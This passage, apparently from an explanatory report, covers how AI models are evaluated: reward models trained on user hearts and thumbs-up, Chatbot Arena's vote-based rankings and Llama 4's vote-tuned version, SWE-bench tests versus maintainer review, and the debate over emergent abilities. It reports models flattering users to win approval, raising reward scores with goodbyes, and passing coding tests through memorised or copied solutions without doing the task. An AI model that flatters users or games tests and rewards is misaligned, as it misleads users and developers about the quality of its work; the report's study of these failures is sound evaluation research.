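| 0.3 | +28% | larger loss of helpfulness, similar loss of safety |

Anyone who looked only at users' reactions would have released the third version. Its tone was noticeably more bubbly, and the researchers found that optimising too strongly for hearts could make a model end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes, and the chatbot could raise its score by saying goodbye. The reward model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, since few people send a heart after a refusal.

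*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper on Meta's conversational characters, reports more firmly that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave no rating to a clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the final answer, which taught the reward model to favour long answers over questions. They also gave many thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The team kept these models as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, where they have less influence.

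OpenAI's planned remedy included giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help where people come to regret advice that they liked at first, but some may keep preferring a flattering assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who could choose between assistants picked the sycophantic one over neutral and challenging alternatives. People assigned to a sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Ratings of the chatbot's answers would not reveal this difference, and counting how many users come back could even reward the flattery.

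### Votes as a public ranking

Developers also use approval to compare finished models. The best-known ranking of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, except that here each score belongs to a whole model instead of a single answer. The site finds the scores that best predict all the votes. This gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and two models can be compared without meeting if they have opponents in common. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

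*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few large companies were able to distort the Chatbot Arena ranking. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that companies could test many private versions of a model and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate image ranking.

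Picking the highest of several noisy scores gives an inflated result even when all the models are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between its two entries. They also submitted two slightly different versions, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

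In reply, Arena pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical entries overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also objected to a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Elsewhere, their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any company could run them.

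Noise alone probably gives an advantage somewhere between these figures. The identical entries had uncertainty ranges of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% ranges, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average look about 22 points better than it is. With more votes per model, the advantage would be closer to Arena's 11 points. Fresh votes remove this advantage, as Arena says, but they don't remove a real difference between versions. Arena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit of private testing. Whether it is a benefit depends on whether the version that visitors like most is also the best in other ways.

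Singh and colleagues have some evidence that training on Arena data may raise a model's score on Arena prompts without improving it more generally. They trained the same small model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% taken from Arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the model's win rate against one of Meta's models rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, its score went from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment can't establish how people would vote. Singh and colleagues had relied on the close match between ArenaHard and the site's rankings, but that match may be weaker for models trained on Arena data.

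Large companies had more of this data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together had received 29.7%.

### Llama 4 and the effect of style

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model built to win votes could differ from the one released to the public. The announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, gave a score of 1,417 on the voting site LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of a model called Maverick. That version ranked second on the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to win people's votes. They released more than 2,000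 of its contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis.

Meta denied a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In an interview reported by The Decoder in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

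The site already had a way to reduce the influence of style, which LMSYS, the group that started the site, described in *Does style matter?* (2024). For each vote, the calculation includes the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length, and similar figures for headings, bold text and lists. It estimates how much each of these helps an answer win, then gives each model the score it would have without that help. Length had about eight times the effect of any kind of formatting. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

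A cheerful tone also wins votes. Arena later had a language model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well lowered the rank of the experimental Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style.

These adjustments can take away too much, because a longer answer may win by including a useful explanation, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate this from padding. They can also take away too little. The original style adjustment moved the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, while the standard version ranked 30 places below the experimental version's unadjusted position. Scores on the site are often close together, so the number of places exaggerates the difference, but much of what Meta had done to win votes was evidently unrelated to length and formatting.

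Arena has since tightened its rules, though *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several private versions of a model. A score based on pre-release votes now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and a company that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models, but a company can still build a model to please voters, as long as it releases that model.

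### What approval captures

The main argument for using approval is that no other measure captures the same things. Singh and colleagues criticise the site but credit it with filling a serious gap, since multiple-choice tests had stopped reflecting the open-ended ways people use chatbots. Visitors bring new prompts every day, in many languages, and can judge whether a joke is funny or an explanation makes sense to them. A program that checks answers can't do this, and a panel of experts would apply its own tastes. Han and colleagues argue similarly for using users' reactions rather than those of paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and may not share users' priorities.

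Evidence also suggests that quick reactions are informative. At Meta, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a new user's reactions that were hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active a week or two later. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried them. But none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation supports using the score to compare models built for other reasons, and is much weaker evidence about a model optimised for the score. Han and colleagues recommend using the score alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

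Approval can also come from people who have examined a model more closely. The clearest warning about the GPT-4o update came from testers' impressions. The testers had spent a long time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, whereas a user can press a thumbs-up button in a second. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on the basis of such impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.

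## Passing tests and writing usable code

Code is easier to mark than prose because a computer can run it and check the result. A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, run commands and edit code by itself. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents count how many of an agent's changes pass automatic tests. But programmers often reject changes that pass, so people can overestimate from a high score how much finished work an agent would deliver.

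### How SWE-bench marks a change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, such as a bug report, that a programmer has since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. After the agent edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set, the regression tests, passes on the old code and is run again to check that the agent hasn't broken anything the tests cover. The agent gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks for which it gets credit.

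Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to each task. It kept 500 and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon regularly quoted their scores on it when they launched new models.

### What the tests leave out

Suppose an online shop's program rejects discount codes typed in lower case. One agent fixes this by converting every code to capitals before looking it up. Another agent copies the discount function and adapts the copy to lower-case codes. Both changes give customers the right price, so both pass the tests. But after the second fix, a programmer who wants to change the shop's discounts will have to edit both the original function and the copy, and may miss one.

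*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists several faults that code can have and still pass the tests: duplicated logic, needless complexity, fragile assumptions, poor error handling and greater use of computing resources. The tests also don't check whether the agent has explained its change in the project's documentation or followed the project's conventions.

Tests can miss errors in what a program does, too. For *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the corrected code for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The benchmark's tests caught 77.1% of the bugs. Tests written by the agents caught 68.1%, including some that the benchmark's tests missed. Agents edited a test file in 81.5% of their changes, but the benchmark gives no credit for this work, however useful it would be to the project.

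The agents also made edits that their fixes didn't need. When the researchers tested these edits, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by causing or hiding an error on similar inputs.

### Asking the people who run the projects

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with people's judgement of the same code. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's changes passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 changes, each for a different issue, and judged that none was ready to be merged into the project without further work.

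| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these problems. Apart from the main function, the changes that passed the tests were not clearly better than those that failed, though four changes are too few for a firm comparison. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. Both projects are large and have strict standards, so the same code might have been acceptable in a smaller, less strict project.

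The second study was larger, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 tasks. Of those changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass.

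Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

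The results were very similar when METR counted every change that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness over details does not fully explain the gap. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time, was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

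It is less clear whether acceptable work is improving as fast as test scores. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR used only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance scores rose faster than test scores.

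Code quality is falling behind test performance only if maintainers accept a smaller fraction of the changes that pass the tests. A slower rise in percentage points does not show this. Suppose maintainers accept half of the passing changes every year. If the share of changes that pass rises from 40% to 80%, the share that is acceptable rises from 20% to 40%. The acceptable share rises by half as many percentage points, but both shares double.

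The agents in this study had only one attempt at each task, while a programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do better.

### When correct work fails

Tests can also reject good code. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

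The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentioned, so an agent that fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for something the agent had not been asked to do. For example, one original fix dealt with three problems and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

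About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. If all 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about 3 more percentage points, however good its code.

Models can sometimes pass a flawed task by reproducing a memorised answer. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, which developers often use to train models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original fix or the exact wording of certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it used memorised release notes for a later version of the software to work out a setting that the tests required but the issue didn't state. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting SWE-bench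 Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted only a few months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. That leaves about 70% that worked properly, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. This may be partly because some tests were too lax. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

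Models rewarded for passing tests also sometimes pass them without doing the task, much as a chatbot can raise a reward model's score without improving its answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied existing solutions.

### From more code to more software

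A company that buys a coding agent usually wants more or better software, and writing the code is only one step towards it. Programmers record small changes as commits, then group the commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and merge. Eventually they publish a release for people to use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

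| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Counting commits gives a rise of 180%, while counting releases gives a rise of 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, developers finish in minutes work that used to take a day. That can be true even though releases have risen much less, because people still have to review the code and decide what to publish.

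Demirer and colleagues estimate how far this human work holds back output with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. As a simplified example, suppose that code, *C*, and human work, *H*, are equally important and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = 1 / ∛(½/*C*³ + ½/*H*³).

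Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26% if people do no more work than before. Larger gains would require AI to take over some of the reviewing or to write code that needs less review.

A count of releases is also a proxy. One release can contain a single correction or a hundred new features, so releases could have become more useful without becoming much more frequent. The researchers also examined use in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

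*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bottleneck at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared developers before and after they began using AI, and with colleagues in the same months, and linked an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once and may or may not have come from AI.

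The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people were not splitting each pull request into several, the simplest way to meet a published target without doing more work. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

As the amount of code grew, people reviewed a smaller share of it, which the company's target didn't measure. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work, covering about 84% of pull requests by the end. A low revert rate is only limited reassurance, because some faults take years to matter. For example, nobody would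 revert the online shop's duplicated discount function, since it gives the right price.

### Judging a whole project

Another approach is to give an agent a complete paid job and ask whether a client would accept the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the original instructions and files. Trained evaluators then judge whether its work meets the instructions at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

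The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Judging the work as a whole is more subjective, yet the evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. This may be partly because the agents rarely succeeded, and it is easy to agree about work that is plainly unusable.

In October 2025 the best agent could satisfy a client on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

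AI agents have therefore improved both on tests and in people's judgement, though at different levels and speeds. When the Remote Labor Index began at 2.5%, the leading models already passed about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the index have risen quickly since then, while scores on SWE-bench Verified were close to the ceiling by early 2026. The method of judging can't explain the whole difference, because the tasks differ too. The index mostly covers work other than programming, and it excludes back-end development (the parts of software that users don't see) because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web browser.

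### Why developers still use tests

Human review would be impractical for much of what developers do with tests. Scoring 64 runs of o3 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would have required OpenAI to mark 32,000 attempts, which would take 8,000 hours by hand at 15 minutes each. Reinforcement learning can require far more attempts than that, and developers also need to score each new version of a model in the same way as the last. Tests are quick and reusable, and other laboratories can rerun them to check the result.

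Test results are also harder to dispute than reviewers' judgements. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, so a company whose model did badly could reasonably blame the reviewers. Anyone can check whether code passed a test, though a company can still dispute whether the test was fair, as OpenAI did.

Passing tests is informative, even if it doesn't mean the work is finished. In METR's first study, a change that had passed needed 26 minutes of work to finish, compared with about 48 for one that had failed. A developer choosing between two agents would usually be right to prefer the one that passes more tests, especially if the difference is large.

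Some developers are trying to keep automatic marking while checking more of what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. A program checks whether a change works, breaks anything, or alters files it should have left alone. It also checks that the agent's own tests detect the fault by running them on the original code, where they should fail. A language model judges matters such as readability.

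The maintainers mark some requirements as essential, and a change that misses any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets and how important they are. Similarly, accurate forces in a molecular simulation couldn't make up for a failure to conserve energy. Version 1.1 also gives zero to an agent caught looking up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

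Stricter marking brings back some of the disagreement that tests avoid. In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same message, but the maintainer required consistent use of the function because the message would be split if someone later changed where the function sends warnings. Lu and colleagues count this as a failure. Another maintainer might have accepted the change and corrected the remaining lines in a minute.

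## Sudden abilities and the choice between exact match and partial credit

Automatic tests give a program no credit for being nearly right. As a model's programs get steadily closer to working, its score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Scoring rules like this are central to a dispute about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. The question matters for safety because developers may not expect a dangerous ability in a larger model if smaller ones show no trace of it.

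### The 2022 claim

As language models gain parameters and training data, their cross-entropy, a measure of their error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve. Developers can extend this curve to estimate a larger model's cross-entropy before they build it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, pointed out that scores on some tasks don't follow such a curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results.

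For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion. On MMLU, where each question has four options, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

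A failure could also mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. PaLM, a Google model with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the same test.

Wei and colleagues had noted that exact match, which gives 1 to an entirely correct answer and 0 to any other, could hide gradual improvement on long answers. On six of the tasks, the cross-entropy of the right answers improved even among small models whose scores had not changed. But they thought the metric was at best part of the explanation for the sudden jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers.

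### How steady improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric could explain much more. Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens, which are small pieces of text such as digits, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. Each token has a probability of 1 − *p* of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give:

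| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising *p* by 0.01 reduces the average number of wrong tokens in a five-token answer by 0.05, whatever the value of *p*. It raises exact match by about 0.3 percentage points when *p* is 0.5 and by about 4 points when *p* is 0.95, because getting one more token right helps only if the other four are right too. With longer answers, exact match stays low until *p* is higher. For 20 tokens, it is 0.01 when *p* is 0.8, 0.12 when *p* is 0.9, and 0.82 when *p* is 0.99.

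If the cross-entropy loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, then *p*, the probability of the correct token, rises smoothly, because it equals exp(−loss). Exact match on an answer of *L* tokens is exp(−*L* × loss), so it can stay close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb.

Small tests make the climb look more abrupt. A model with a *p* of 0.3 gets 0.24% of five-token answers right, so it has about a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 right, enough to show that it has some ability.

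Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump in another way. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question goes from 49% to 51%, its score on the question goes from 0 to 1. Its Brier score, the squared error in the probability, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent in practice, so they tested whether the explanation held for real models. They asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this metric, performance improved steadily with size.

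Koyejo explained the case for partial credit to Quanta Magazine (2024). If the question is 100 plus 278, an answer of 376 seems much more accurate than −9.34, but exact match gives both zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues also kept exact match and generated more test questions. Even the smallest model then scored above chance on both tasks, so small models had seemed to lack the ability partly because the original test had too few questions. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*ᴸ predicts.

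"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" next examined claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claimed cases were measured by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, and only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced any. This would be weak evidence if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics anyway. If they accounted for 90% of all results, for example, jumps would be hardly more frequent under them than under the others. Re-scoring gives more direct evidence. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared when the Brier score was used instead.

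In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct them seemed to appear suddenly. Similarly, networks that improved steadily at recognising single handwritten characters appeared to improve suddenly when they scored only for getting three in a row right.

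This proves that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still gain abilities suddenly, and that their claim was only about some of the cases already reported.

### When only the right answer is useful

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the sceptics that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 doesn't help test whether a model can add.

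Wei also objected that any partial-credit scheme would be arbitrary. If the right answer is 378, then 376 and 978 have the same edit distance because each has one wrong digit, but 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. A metric based on the size of the error would score 376 much better, and neither metric is obviously the right one for addition.

Partial credit makes more sense when a person can use or repair an imperfect answer. Suppose a model transcribes a 200-word speech and has a 99% chance of getting each word right. If the errors are independent, the transcript has only a 13% chance of being perfect, but it contains two wrong words on average. An editor would have about twice as much work correcting a transcript with four errors. For the accountant's total, by contrast, a sharp rise in exact match makes the model much more useful, even if its underlying improvement was gradual.

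Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict exact match in advance. In principle, the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues can do this. Suppose a model's loss per token on five-token answers is 1.6, and a model ten times as large has a loss of 0.8. Their exact-match scores would be 0.03% and 2%, which might look like no ability. If the loss halves again with each tenfold increase in size, the next two models should score 14% and 37%. But the forecast depends on the trend in loss continuing and the errors remaining roughly independent. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that such forecasts worked, and cited a BIG-Bench task of converting phonetic symbols in which the cross-entropy curve itself bent sharply.

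### Thresholds in pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave more evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 datasets against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less.

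On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school maths problems in each language, the models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. After that, their scores climbed. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because the loss also depends on the training text and on how it is divided into tokens.)

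Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and the Chinese exam with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability stayed at the level of guessing until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task.

Their argument is easiest to see with two models that know nothing about the subject. On questions with four options, one model always puts 100% on option A, and the other always puts 25% on each option. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four options, so the first model averages 1.5 and the second averages 0.75. Both models get a quarter of the questions right, and the second has a much better score only because it is less overconfident. Du and colleagues therefore count an improvement as real only once the Brier score is below 0.75.

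They applied this to the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. If those Brier scores were averages over the options, only the largest model did better than it would have by giving every option equal probability. The smooth improvement among the smaller models could then have come from more cautious guesses, and the ability to choose the right answer could have appeared only in the largest model.

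These results are stronger evidence that abilities can be hard to predict than that they arrive all at once. Scores rose gradually once the loss had passed the threshold, but nobody looking only at the flat part of the curve could have predicted the rise. The evidence is weaker for the maths problems because Du and colleagues scored those only by exact match, so the threshold there may still have come from the metric.

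### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

A year after the original reply, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that a continuous metric was not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). For five model families on 12 benchmarks, they measured how closely the result on each question followed the computation used in training.

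On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers divided the probability by the total probability of all the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring normally requires. Using the Brier score changed little after that, and using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

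The division makes scores harder to forecast because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. If it gives the other three options 20% each, it chooses correctly and has a Brier score of 0.48. If it gives one wrong option the remaining 60%, it chooses wrongly and has a Brier score of 0.72. Someone who forecast only the 40% couldn't tell which case would occur. The probabilities of right and wrong options also tended to rise together as models improved, so a model could give the right answer a higher probability without getting better at choosing it.

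*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling pretraining loss on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could matter too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used more answer choices. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the number of choices may not be the cause.

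### Forecasting from models that score near zero

Later work has had more success with forecasts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a simple formula to the results of models that they had trained at Apple. If *Q* is accuracy and *C* is the computation used in training, then

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ,

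where *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. The *p*ᴸ model leads to the same form. Taking logarithms of exp(−*L* × loss) gives −log *Q* = *L* × loss, so if the loss falls as a power of computation, −log *Q* does too, and a longer answer only makes *A* larger. The fit doesn't confirm that model, though, because the formula also worked on multiple-choice tests once the researchers had adjusted for guessing.

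The researchers used the formula to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as any model used to fit it. Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 2 percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on the maths problems in GSM8K. But they had left out any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such low scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore extend a rise that has already begun, but it was not tested on the harder problem of predicting a rise before it starts.

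van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackled that problem by making the questions easier. One of their methods shows the model part of a worked solution, with the remaining words hidden. Without hints, a family of models called Delphi scored close to zero on GSM8K until training reached 10²² operations. With half of the words in the solution visible, every model above about 10¹⁹ operations scored more than 7%. The small models now had a trend to extend.

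The researchers found that more help and more computation had similar effects. They therefore fitted one S-shaped curve to

*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃,

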